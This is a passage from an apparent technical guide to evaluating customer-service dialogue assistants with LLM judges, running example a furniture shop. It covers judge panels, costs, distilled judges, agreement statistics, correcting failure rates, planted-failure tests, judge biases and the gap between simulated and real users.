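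Some providers don't reveal the probabilities this method needs. A judge that has just explained why the assistant failed will also tend to give nearly all the probability to a low score, so an expected score probably adds most when the judge gives its verdict before its explanation. For yes-or-no criteria, a probability of "yes" near 0.5 also marks a verdict worth checking.

### One judge or a panel

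A panel takes the majority vote or average of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single judge, and costs three times as much.

Real judges seem closer to the second case. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based evaluation, reports that asking the same model several times changed results only slightly. Using different companies' models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from independent errors. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

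Some of these shared errors may be differences in strictness. The judges read rewritten rubrics, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions, and most of the judges gave lower marks than people did. A panel that takes a plain majority vote can't correct for that either, because all its members are too strict. The learned combination of judges that Subasic and colleagues tested did considerably better than single judges, perhaps because it was fitted to human ratings and could correct for strictness. A developer with money for three judges would probably do better to spend some of it on human labels.

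### Letting the judge look things up

Suppose the assistant tells the customer that it has ordered her replacement lamp. A judge can't verify this from the transcript alone, but it could by checking the shop's order database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that can gather such evidence before deciding. The judge chooses an action, such as a search or a database query, adds the result to its evidence, and repeats this until it is ready to give a verdict. Among 34 judges with tools, the most common abilities were running code and searching.

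You et al. compared five judges that carry out extra checks with three trained judges that only reason about what they are given. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from two, the best checking judge scored 83.7% and the best reasoning-only judge 73.9%, but the other four checking judges scored only 50–67%. On the harder JudgeBench, the best reasoning-only judge was slightly ahead, at 67.7% to 66.7%. The systems use different underlying models, so these scores are weak evidence about the checks themselves. Both benchmarks also supply complete pairs of answers, so hardly any information is missing and a judge gains little from looking things up.

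The drawbacks of giving the judge tools are easier to predict. Each extra check takes time and money, the judge can misread what it finds, and a retrieved page may contain text that manipulates it. If the developer knows in advance which facts matter, fetching them with ordinary software and putting them in the prompt is simpler, as the furniture shop can do with its order records. Tools are worth the trouble when the necessary evidence varies too much between conversations to be chosen in advance.

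### What 10,000 conversations cost

Suppose the shop wants to judge 10,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each on five criteria, in separate calls. The judge has to read

10,000 × 3,000 × 5 = 150 million tokens

plus the criteria and instructions. The price varies enormously. On 6 October 2026 the list price of Perplexity's Decider was $0.02 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, so 150 million tokens would cost $3. In practice it would be $0.60, because the Decider assesses all five criteria in one request.

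General language models cost far more. Based on the spending Rao and Callison-Burch report for their runs of 19 September 2026, 50,000 verdicts would cost about $18 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $42 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $205 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Judging by Jev's bill, the texts in those runs averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so the shop's longer conversations might cost twice as much.

The table shows the possible savings at a round price of $1 per million input tokens. It leaves out the cost of the judge's replies.

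| Method | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate calls per conversation | 150 million | $150 |
| Five separate calls, with repeated text at a tenth of the price | 150 million, of which 120 million at the lower price | $42 |
| One call for all five criteria | 30 million | $30 |
| Five separate calls for a random 1,000 conversations | 15 million | $15 |
| Jev for everything, then a larger judge for the most doubtful fifth of verdicts | 30 million by each | $31 |

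The second row relies on caching. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt starts the same way. The discount varies, and the row uses an assumed price for cached text of a tenth of the normal price. The discount applies only if the conversation comes before the criterion, as it does in the *Audio MultiChallenge* prompt. If the criterion came first, the five prompts would differ almost from the start and caching would save nothing. For a short reply and a very long rubric, the rubric should come first. *RubriX* (2026) points out that a judge with every level description in its prompt otherwise processes them all again for each judgment.

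Caching makes separate calls cost nearly the same as a single call, so price is no longer a strong reason to ask about everything at once. But caching doesn't reduce the cost of output. If each of the judge's 50,000 replies contained 80 tokens and output cost $5 per million tokens, the replies would add $20. Reasoning for 500 tokens before each verdict would add $125, which is more than the total input cost in any row but the first.

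Sampling saves the most and is often good enough. If the assistant asks again for the order number in 4% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will give an estimate within about 1.2 percentage points of the true figure, 19 times out of 20. This margin ignores the judge's own mistakes, which a larger sample doesn't remove. But the sample will contain only about 40 of the 400 affected conversations. It also has about a 35% chance of missing a fault that occurs in ten of the 10,000 conversations, which matters if the fault is serious, such as giving out another customer's address.

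The last row is a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles everything and passes on its least confident verdicts to a larger judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on most graded criteria, the decision models' low-confidence verdicts were more often wrong. Cascades therefore cost less than sending everything to the larger judge in separate calls, but they hardly improve accuracy. Even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the cut-off, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. A cascade doesn't pass on the cheap judge's confident mistakes, and the larger judge would have repeated most of them anyway.

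A cheaper judge may also be enough by itself for some purposes, such as ranking systems. In one *Autorubric* test, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the competing systems in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a fifth or sixth of the cost, although the top two systems were too close to separate with confidence. *Autorubric* warns that such a judge may not be accurate enough on individual criteria, which a diagnosis depends on.

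### Small judges trained on the verdicts of large ones

A developer who has to judge millions of conversations can train a small model to reproduce a large judge's verdicts. In an early example, *JudgeLM*, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to about 100,000 questions and spent about $4,000 collecting its scores and reasons. They used these to train judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight processors if it gave scores without reasons. The largest agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of pairs.

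On a separate set with human labels, the largest *JudgeLM* judge agreed with people 75% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, so a trained judge can sometimes surpass its teacher. But *JudgeLM* learned from only one teacher, and mostly from single answers. Tang and colleagues extended the idea to multi-turn conversations and five teachers with their evaluator, MTDEval.

#### Collecting the labels

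Tang and colleagues started from a large collection of Chinese conversations, kept those with two to ten turns, and translated them into English. Other language models wrote alternative replies to the same user messages, so that each example was a pair of dialogues, A and B. The replies in a pair differed in length by at most ten words, so that the evaluator would not learn to prefer longer replies.

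Five judges then labelled each pair: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and creativity, and for the dialogue overall, the judge chose A, B or "Fair" (a tie). Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair unless each judge made the same choices both times. That left about 11,000 pairs. The filter removes unreliable labels, but it also removes many of the close cases an evaluator might learn the most from.

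#### Estimating how far to trust each judge

MTDEval has two parts. The first is ArmoRM, an existing model with 8 billion parameters that converts a dialogue into a long list of numbers. The second is a small network that converts those numbers into a quality score f. Tang and colleagues trained only the second part.

The method treats the true quality of a dialogue as uncertain, with a bell curve centred on f and a standard deviation of σ. The probability that B is better than A is then

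P(B) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If B's score is higher by one σ, it is about 0.76.

The judges' labels are only evidence about which dialogue is better. Each judge j therefore has two reliability values: α_j is the probability that it chooses B when B really is better, and β_j the probability that it chooses A when A really is. Because nobody knows which dialogue is better, the probability of seeing a particular set of labels has to cover both possibilities:

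L = P(B) · Π Pr(label_j | B is better) + P(A) · Π Pr(label_j | A is better)

The symbol Π means multiplying together the probabilities for all the judges except those that chose "Fair". Training adjusts the small network and all the α and β values at the same time to make the labels in the whole collection as probable as possible. A judge that often contradicts the emerging consensus ends up with low α and β values, which reduce its influence.

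Suppose one judge has α and β of 0.9 and chooses B, while two others have α and β of 0.6 and choose A. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is better. If the scores start equal, the probability that B is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though a majority vote would have chosen A.

The formula assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. If five judges with values of 0.8 all choose B, it gives odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of B. Those odds are far too high, because judges often share mistakes. Even complete agreement among the judges doesn't show that people would agree with them.

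The method also has a mathematical weakness. Reversing all the quality scores, while replacing each α with 1 − β and each β with 1 − α, leaves L unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a group of judges is good or usually wrong. Tang and colleagues start all the reliability values at 0.5, which favours neither interpretation. Their evaluator did learn to give better dialogues higher scores, but anyone who reuses the method should start the values above 0.5.

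#### Results and speed

The table compares MTDEval with ArmoRM, the model it builds on, and with four of the large judges that labelled its training data. The first four rows give the share of human preferences each model matched, with ties included, and the last two give its correlation with human ratings.

| Test | MTDEval | ArmoRM | Four large judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, pairs | 71.2% | 57.8% | 68.6–70.2% |
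| MT-Bench, pairs | 79.0% | 64.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| xDial-IEval, pairs | 76.7% | 69.9% | 79.9–81.3% |
| Daily-MTD, pairs | 65.3% | 61.3% | 64.9–68.0% |
| MT-Bench, ratings | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Daily-MTD, ratings | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67–0.69 |

MTDEval comes close to the large judges on most tests, and its training clearly improved on ArmoRM. It is weaker at scoring dialogues one at a time, especially on MT-Bench, which isn't surprising since it was trained only on comparisons. The large judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have widened the gap.

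Versions of MTDEval that learned from a single judge did worse than the one that learned from all five. But the exact number of judges seems to matter little, since removing DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers considered the most reliable, lowered the results on pairs by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Averaged over the ten qualities, MTDEval matched human preferences 72.9% of the time and GPT-4o 71.3%. But MTDEval reached only 72% on accuracy and 68% on relevance, where GPT-4o reached 86% on both. It made up for this on qualities such as how natural the conversation sounded, where it scored 79% to GPT-4o's 59%. For a shop that mainly worries about false promises to customers, the accuracy score matters more than the average.

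MTDEval is fast because it computes a score in one pass without generating text. On two consumer graphics cards, it took 0.10 seconds to rate a dialogue and 0.19 seconds to compare two. Prometheus 2, a trained judge of similar size that writes out its assessment, took 1.36 and 3.23 seconds. At MTDEval's speed, rating 10,000 dialogues as short as those in the test would take about 17 minutes.

These faster judges are less useful for diagnosis. MTDEval can't identify the turn where the furniture shop's assistant went wrong, and it needs new labels and more training to check a new criterion. The decision models are more flexible because they read each criterion as text, but they don't explain their answers either. The shop could use a small judge to score every conversation and an ordinary LLM judge to examine the few hundred with the lowest scores. It would still need to send the LLM judge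 a random sample of the rest, because the small judge can give a high score to a pleasant conversation in which the assistant promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer.

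## Checking the judge against human annotators

The furniture shop can have a judge score every conversation its assistant holds, but the shop needs labels from people to find out how often the judge is wrong. Usually, several people label a sample that covers every important kind of conversation, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer measures how well these annotators agree with each other, then compares the judge's verdicts with their labels separately for each failure category.

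### Drawing the sample and labelling it blind

If failures are rare, a plain random sample contains few of them, so it is often better to stratify, which means dividing the conversations into groups and drawing a set number from each. Useful groupings include length, product, and whether the judge flagged the conversation. The developer must then weight each group's results by its share of all conversations.

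The weights can greatly change the estimated share of failures that the judge catches. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of the shop's 10,000 conversations, and the shop samples 100 of those and 100 of the rest. Annotators confirm 50 of the flagged ones and find 5 failures among the others. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents 12 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 88, so the judge caught about 600 failures and missed about 440. It therefore caught about 58% of failures. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50 of 55, or 91%.

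Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) give an example of blind labelling in *DIALFORK*. They studied assistants that stop following the right procedure partway through a conversation, for example by confirming a flat viewing without asking which flat the user wants to see. To create these failures, they generated a normal conversation between two language models, then reran it from the same random seed and gave the assistant a faulty instruction at a chosen turn. Thirty volunteers first rated how well the assistant followed its steps, without knowing whether the conversation contained a planted failure. The annotation tool then revealed the faulty instruction and asked whether the assistant had carried it out, and from which turn. The volunteers could not change earlier answers.

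Sometimes the tool showed an instruction that the assistant had never received. Volunteers wrongly confirmed it in 8% of normal conversations, but in 45% of conversations that contained a different failure. Some of the descriptions partly fitted the real failure, but people also seem to accept a mistaken explanation quite easily when they can see that something went wrong. Annotators who only approve or reject the judge's verdicts would probably do the same, which would make the judge look better than it is.

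At least part of the sample needs two or more annotators. In this study 70 of the 428 conversations had them, and the volunteers agreed about the faulty instruction 83% of the time. The developer should also set aside some labelled conversations and not use them when revising the judge's prompt. Otherwise the revisions may fit quirks of the conversations used to make them, and the final figures will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

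Burdisso and colleagues calculated that about 380 conversations are enough to estimate any overall rate to within 5 percentage points. Estimating the share of failures that the judge catches takes many more, because only the failed conversations can be used. If a tenth of the 380 conversations are failures, there are only 38 to use, and an estimate that the judge catches 60% of failures could be off by about 16 points either way.

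### Measuring agreement when failures are rare

Suppose people and the judge label the same 100 conversations for one failure category, with these results:

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People mark a failure | 6 | 4 |
| People mark no failure | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 90 conversations. But a judge that never flagged anything would also agree with people on 90. Cohen's kappa, the κ that PARADISE applied to task success, corrects for this. P(A) is now the share of conversations on which the two sides agree, and P(E) the share on which they would agree if each side handed out its labels at random, at its usual rate. People mark 10% as failures and the judge flags 12%, so

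P(E) = 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)) = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

The judge that never flags anything has a κ of 0.

A developer also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Recall is the share of real failures the judge finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 6 of 12, or 50%. A shop that wants to catch every false promise cares mostly about recall, while an engineer who reads the flagged conversations wants good precision.

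κ depends on how common the failure is. If only 2% of the conversations were failures, and the same judge missed failures and raised false alarms at the same rates, κ would fall to about 0.22. A difference in κ between a common category and a rare one therefore doesn't measure only the judge's skill.

Because of this problem, Burdisso and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label, it sets P(E) = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two sides' failure rates. In the example, π is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.88, compared with 0.49 for κ. But the judge that never flags anything scores even higher, at 0.89. AC1 is therefore a bad way to choose a judge for finding rare failures, though it is reasonable for showing that annotators agree about a lopsided set of labels. The four counts in the table are more useful for choosing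 a judge than either coefficient.

Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan (2026) give a real example of lopsided labels in *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation*. They trained a small model to play patients with substance use disorder so that novice counsellors could practise. An LLM judge checked whether the patient's replies expressed particular beliefs, emotions and habits. Five doctoral students in computer science then assessed 51 of the judge's matches, and a majority of them accepted 47.

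On average, the students agreed with the majority 89.8% of the time, and they were unanimous on 32 of the 51 items. A student who accepted every match without reading it would agree with the majority on 47 items, or 92%. The published figures imply that 12 items had one dissenter and 7 had two, which puts a version of κ for several annotators between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on which items divided them. Because the students saw only matches that the judge had proposed, their answers give some evidence of the judge's precision but can't be used to estimate its recall.

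Naduvilakandy and colleagues also compared the judge, GPT-5 Mini, with the larger GPT-5 on 493 items. They report a κ of 0.54, but the counts in their table give 0.79. Their conclusion that the two judges broadly agree still holds, and the discrepancy is a good reason to publish the counts. However, agreement between two models from the same company is not evidence that either agrees with clinicians.

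### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a usable estimate of how common a failure is. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they call recall "sensitivity". Specificity is the share of good conversations that the judge correctly leaves alone, here 84 of 90, or 93.3%. The judge's flags consist of the real failures it finds plus its false alarms:

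flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop releases a new version of the assistant and the judge flags 20% of its conversations. The corrected estimate is

(0.20 + 0.933 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.933 − 1) = 0.133 / 0.533 = 25%

So the judge is undercounting failures, because it misses more than it flags by mistake. Of every 100 conversations, it now flags 15 correctly and 5 wrongly, so its precision is 75%, up from 50%, even though the judge itself has not changed.

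The estimate of 25% is very uncertain because the sensitivity of 60% comes from only ten known failures. The judge found six of them, which is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 31% to 83%. With those two values, the formula gives true failure rates of 54% and 17%. Uncertainty about specificity widens the range further. If the judge had found 60 of 100 known failures, the range from sensitivity alone would shrink to about 21% to 31%.

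The formula also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed since people labelled the sample. If the new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes, the judge may miss more of them, and the corrected rate will be too low. A negative corrected rate is a warning sign. With this judge, it occurs whenever the flagged rate is below 6.7%, the rate that false alarms alone should produce.

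### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

If the shop can label a random sample of the very conversations it wants to count, it doesn't have to assume that old error rates still hold. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for this situation. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the sample:

estimate = H + λ (J_all − J_sample)

H is the share of the sample that people mark as failures. J_sample is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and J_all is the share of all conversations that it flags. The number λ controls how much the judge's verdicts count.

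In the 100 labelled conversations from the table, people marked 10% as failures and the judge flagged 12%. If the judge flags 14% of all 10,000 conversations, the sample probably contains slightly too few failures, so the estimate should go up. With λ = 1, the simplest version of the method, it rises from 10% to 12%.

But with this judge, the simplest version, λ = 1, makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error from sampling, rises from 3.0 percentage points with human labels alone to 3.2, because the judge contradicts people in 10 of the 100 conversations, which adds noise. The best λ is about the slope of a regression of the human labels on the judge's verdicts, which is 0.45 here. That gives an estimate of 10.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 132 conversations to get the same standard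 error.

In general, if the judge's verdicts are plentiful and correlate with the human labels at ρ, the best λ makes 100 human labels about as informative as 100 / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. The judge in the example has a ρ of 0.49. A judge with a ρ of 0.9 would make 100 labels as informative as more than 500. A poor judge does little damage if λ is well chosen, because λ will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human labels.

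### Planting failures to test the judge

Developers can also create more known failures. *RankJudge* has a language model write two conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report, and insert a flaw into one turn of one conversation. The judge must pick the better conversation, the turn with the flaw, and the flaw's category. It gets credit only if all three are right, so guessing the better conversation correctly is not enough.

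A second model call checks each pair for stray errors. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 652 passed this check and later filters. The researchers also read 120 pairs themselves and found 17 mislabelled or ambiguous. Most of these were among the hardest pairs for the judges, so the researchers dropped the hardest 5%. This improves the labels but probably discards some subtle flaws that a good judge should catch.

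*RankJudge* tested 21 judges and gave both judges and pairs Elo ratings, as in chess. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has odds of 10 to 1 of getting it completely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, and GPT-OSS-20B came last with 762. The hardest flaw to catch was failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant, and pairs with this flaw had a typical rating of 1,525. These ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets a typical such pair completely right about 92% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B about 1% of the time. Invented answers were among the easiest flaws to catch, with a typical rating of 849.

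Weak judges overused the label "evasion", which means that the assistant avoided the question. The worst judge applied it 41.6 percentage points too often. A developer relying on such a judge could try to fix evasion when the real problem was self-contradiction. Better prompts may not help much. The researchers tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, including one with decision rules and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the model remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 with the ordinary prompt.

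The main weakness of planted flaws is that one model must be able to write them and another must be able to confirm them. Only 30 of 174 attempts to write a disorganised answer reached the final test, compared with 140 of 171 for unnecessary refusals. A judge's recall on planted failures may therefore be quite different from its recall on a real assistant's failures, and shouldn't be used in the correction formula without a check.

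Burdisso and colleagues combined planted failures with human labels to choose a judge. They compared 13 set-ups of five models. Each model ran with the volunteers' instructions and with a version that added descriptions of the rating scale, and three models also ran with reasoning switched on. The researchers ranked the set-ups by their agreement with people on three tasks. They ruled out Gemma4-31B, which had written the conversations, even though it did best on these tasks. They chose Qwen3.6-35B with the volunteers' own instructions, then tested this set-up unchanged on two other tasks.

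The table shows its results on 25 held-out conversations that several people had labelled, with Krippendorff's α for the last two questions.

| Question | Measure | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant carry out the faulty instruction? | AC1 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| How well did it follow its steps, from 0 to 100? | α | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| At which turn did the failure start? | α | 0.89 | 0.82 |

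The judge looks better than a second person on two questions, but 25 conversations are far too few to show that it is. The 95% confidence interval for the first human figure is 0.28 to 0.86. Burdisso and colleagues sensibly claim only that the judge falls within the range of human agreement.

On the larger set that people had labelled, which includes conversations used to choose the judge, the judge confirmed 85% of the planted failures, compared with 91% for people. It never confirmed a false description in a normal conversation, while people did so 8% of the time. The judge most often missed failures where the assistant switched to a closely related task, such as searching for hotels instead of booking one, or followed every step but added a distracting habit.

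### Calibrating the judge to individual annotators

All these comparisons assume a single human label, but annotators use rating scales differently, so a judge may match a strict annotator and disagree with a generous one. Averaging their ratings hides this difference. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict each annotator's ratings.

GPT-3.5 received nine questions about each conversation, one on the user's overall satisfaction and eight on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of sources. It assigned a probability to every possible answer, and a small neural network used these probabilities to predict how a particular annotator would rate the conversation. The network's hidden-layer weights have the form W + W_a, where W is the same for everyone and W_a is an adjustment for annotator a. The network can therefore learn from all the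 annotators what a bad conversation looks like, and also learn that one of them rarely gives the top mark.

For the training data, 24 professional annotators produced 741 sets of ratings of conversations with simulated users. For the test, 13 of the annotators held 223 conversations with assistants about Microsoft's cloud services and rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 4.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
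|---|---|---|
| The average mark from the training data, every time | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's own expected score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That score, calibrated to each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, without individual weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, calibrated to each annotator | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The uncalibrated judge is worse than a constant guess. Asking the eight extra questions and learning each annotator's habits both help, and the full method has half the error of the constant guess.

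The full method's low error of 0.40 on the simulated conversations is hard to reconcile with its correlation of only 0.40. Always predicting one well-chosen score gives an error of 0.82, and predictions with that correlation can lower it by at most about 8%, to about 0.75. Perhaps Hashemi and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each annotator and averaged them. If so, much of the improvement comes from learning how generous each annotator is, which helps little in deciding which of two conversations is better. The correlation of 0.35 is the safer guide to what the method achieves.

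When the researchers gave the network each annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The rubric therefore covered much of what makes users satisfied, and the main obstacle was GPT-3.5's poor answers to its questions. A current model would presumably do better. Calibrating to individual annotators is still useful when the same experts rate conversations month after month, but it can't be done for a customer we know nothing about.

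### Testing for biases

A judge can agree well with people overall and still make predictable mistakes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, looked for such mistakes in judges of trajectories, which are full records of an assistant's work on a task, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Each of their 1,171 test items pairs a good trajectory with a flawed one for the same task, so guessing gets 50% right.

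Panels of language models produced most of the reference answers. Two people also compared the trajectories in 291 pairs, and their agreement with each other (κ) ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. This shows that people can agree on the task, but it doesn't measure whether they agreed with the panels.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that four judges got right. The last one is a reward model that produces only a score.

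| Judge | Hard planning over several turns | Refusing unsafe requests | Tools that don't help | Average of all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

The averages are almost the same, but GPT-5 is the best of the four on safety refusals and does worse than guessing on hard planning. A developer should therefore check each category separately.

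#### Position

To measure position bias, a developer can run every comparison in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of the two orders so that a judge couldn't score higher because of where the right answer appeared. Averaging doesn't make an unreliable judge reliable, since a judge that always picks the first conversation gets exactly 50% accuracy. When comparing two versions of an assistant, the developer could count a changed verdict as a tie. Scoring conversations one at a time avoids position bias.

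#### Length

A judge with a length bias rewards long answers whether or not they are better. To test for it, a developer can pad some replies with harmless filler and see whether the scores rise. It also helps to check how well length alone predicts the human labels. In Burdisso and colleagues' data, differences in length had a correlation of 0.36–0.37 with how far people thought a conversation had strayed from its procedure, so a judge that only counted words would have shown some agreement with people without assessing whether the procedure was followed.

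The remedy, as with MTDEval's training data, is to use pairs of similar length. Wang and colleagues matched lengths fairly well for most groups. In hard multi-turn planning, the good trajectories average 6,523 tokens and the flawed ones 6,554. For safety refusals, however, the good trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the flawed ones 2,233, so a judge biased toward longer trajectories would do badly there even if it could assess safety well.

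#### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text written by its own model. *RankJudge* tested this by changing the model that wrote the conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

The researchers call this self-preference, but a preference for the judge's own style can't explain it, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model detects a flaw more easily when it would have written the flaw the same way. To test for ordinary self-preference, researchers can collect human labels for several assistants and check whether the judge overrates the one built on its own model. The safest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, as Burdisso and colleagues did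 when they ruled out their best candidate.

#### Needless tool calls

Wang and colleagues found that judges often scored an assistant that answered directly lower than one that called tools it didn't need. If a user asked for the shop's opening hours, which are already in the assistant's instructions, such a judge would prefer an assistant that searched the order database first. Judges also tended to reward an assistant for retrying a failed call, even if it repeated the same mistake.

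These findings come from reading the judges' errors, and the researchers don't report how often each type occurs. A developer can measure the problem with pairs that differ only in one useless call. If the judge prefers the version with the extra call, the rubric needs a criterion for whether each call was necessary. The rubric should also penalise omitting a needed call, because otherwise the judge may err in the opposite direction, as happened with the *ToolTurns* rubric.

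#### Long conversations

Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that compared two trajectories lost the most accuracy, probably because their inputs were twice as long. However, there is little evidence about very long inputs. The longest single trajectory has fewer than 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter, so probably only a few pairs reach 32,000.

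In long conversations, judges also lost track of changes to the user's request. If a customer ordered a white lampshade and then switched to green, a weak judge might reward the assistant for completing the original order. Developers can check for this by measuring the judge's agreement with human annotators separately for short, medium and long conversations. They can shorten the input by having the judge score one conversation at a time or read only the relevant part, though it still needs the facts and promises from earlier turns.

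### When a judge can replace annotators

The case for replacing annotators is strongest when the questions are clear and there are many conversations to label. Burdisso and colleagues' volunteers needed 12.6 hours for 526 judgments. At that speed, labeling all 36,278 conversations would take almost 870 hours, so in practice the choice was between a judge and no labels. Hashemi and colleagues likewise expect accurate automatic assessment to be useful where human assessment was never feasible. If a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, it is hard to justify paying for another person's opinion on every conversation.

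One argument for keeping human annotators is that a judge's mistakes don't average out, because one judge may make the same mistake in every conversation, while different people tend to make different ones. Burdisso and colleagues calibrated their judge against people and don't treat it as a second source of truth. Wang and colleagues doubt that general language models are reliable enough to score single trajectories during reinforcement learning. Good agreement with people doesn't by itself make a judge a good source of rewards.

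On balance, a judge can take over routine counting of a failure if people agree on what the failure is, the judge has good recall and precision on conversations not used to tune it, and the new conversations resemble the labelled ones. For the furniture shop, "asks for information the user already gave" probably meets these conditions. The shop should still label a small random sample of conversations after each major change to the assistant, and it can also use that sample for prediction-powered inference.

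The judge can only supplement annotators on qualities people disagree about, such as warmth, and on rare and serious failures. If the labelled sample contains no case of the assistant giving out another customer's address, the shop can't calculate the judge's recall for that failure. It can plant some cases to see whether the judge catches obvious ones, and have people read everything the judge flags, but a week without flags wouldn't mean that no address had leaked.

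## Finding where and why a dialogue model fails

To diagnose a dialogue model from a judge's verdicts, a developer has to choose which conversations to judge, locate the first error in each failed one, count these errors by category and condition, and test what causes the common ones.

### Where the conversations come from

Logged conversations with real users are the best evidence of how often a fault occurs in practice. But they contain few examples of rare situations, and they leave out customers who tried the assistant once and now phone instead. They also can't show how a new version would have behaved.

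Scripted situations let the developer choose what the user will do, such as changing her mind about a colour, and test it as often as necessary. But scripts cover only what somebody thought of, and the overall failure rate depends on the mix of situations tested. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant fails in 30% of tests where the customer changes her mind and in 5% of tests where she doesn't. With equal numbers of both, it fails 17.5% of the time. If only 2% of real customers change their minds, the expected failure rate in use is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%.

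A user simulator produces whole conversations cheaply and responds to whatever each version of the model says, but it may not behave like a real customer.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and simulated users. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an assistant to change an order or a flight, and a program then checks the shop's or airline's database. In the study, 451 people played the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same assistant. The table compares the people with one simulator, GPT-4o.

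| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more details at once and to use less accusatory language than real users. A simulated customer might open with her name, email address, order number and date of purchase, while a real one might just say she needs help with a return. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would rarely see what its assistant does when a customer leaves out the order number.

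The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Models trained specially to imitate users did not solve the problem. One of them, UserLM, scored 62.0 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to people, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which studies simulators used in training, by contrast describes UserLM as more realistic than prompted models. The people in these comparisons were paid to play a role, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more.

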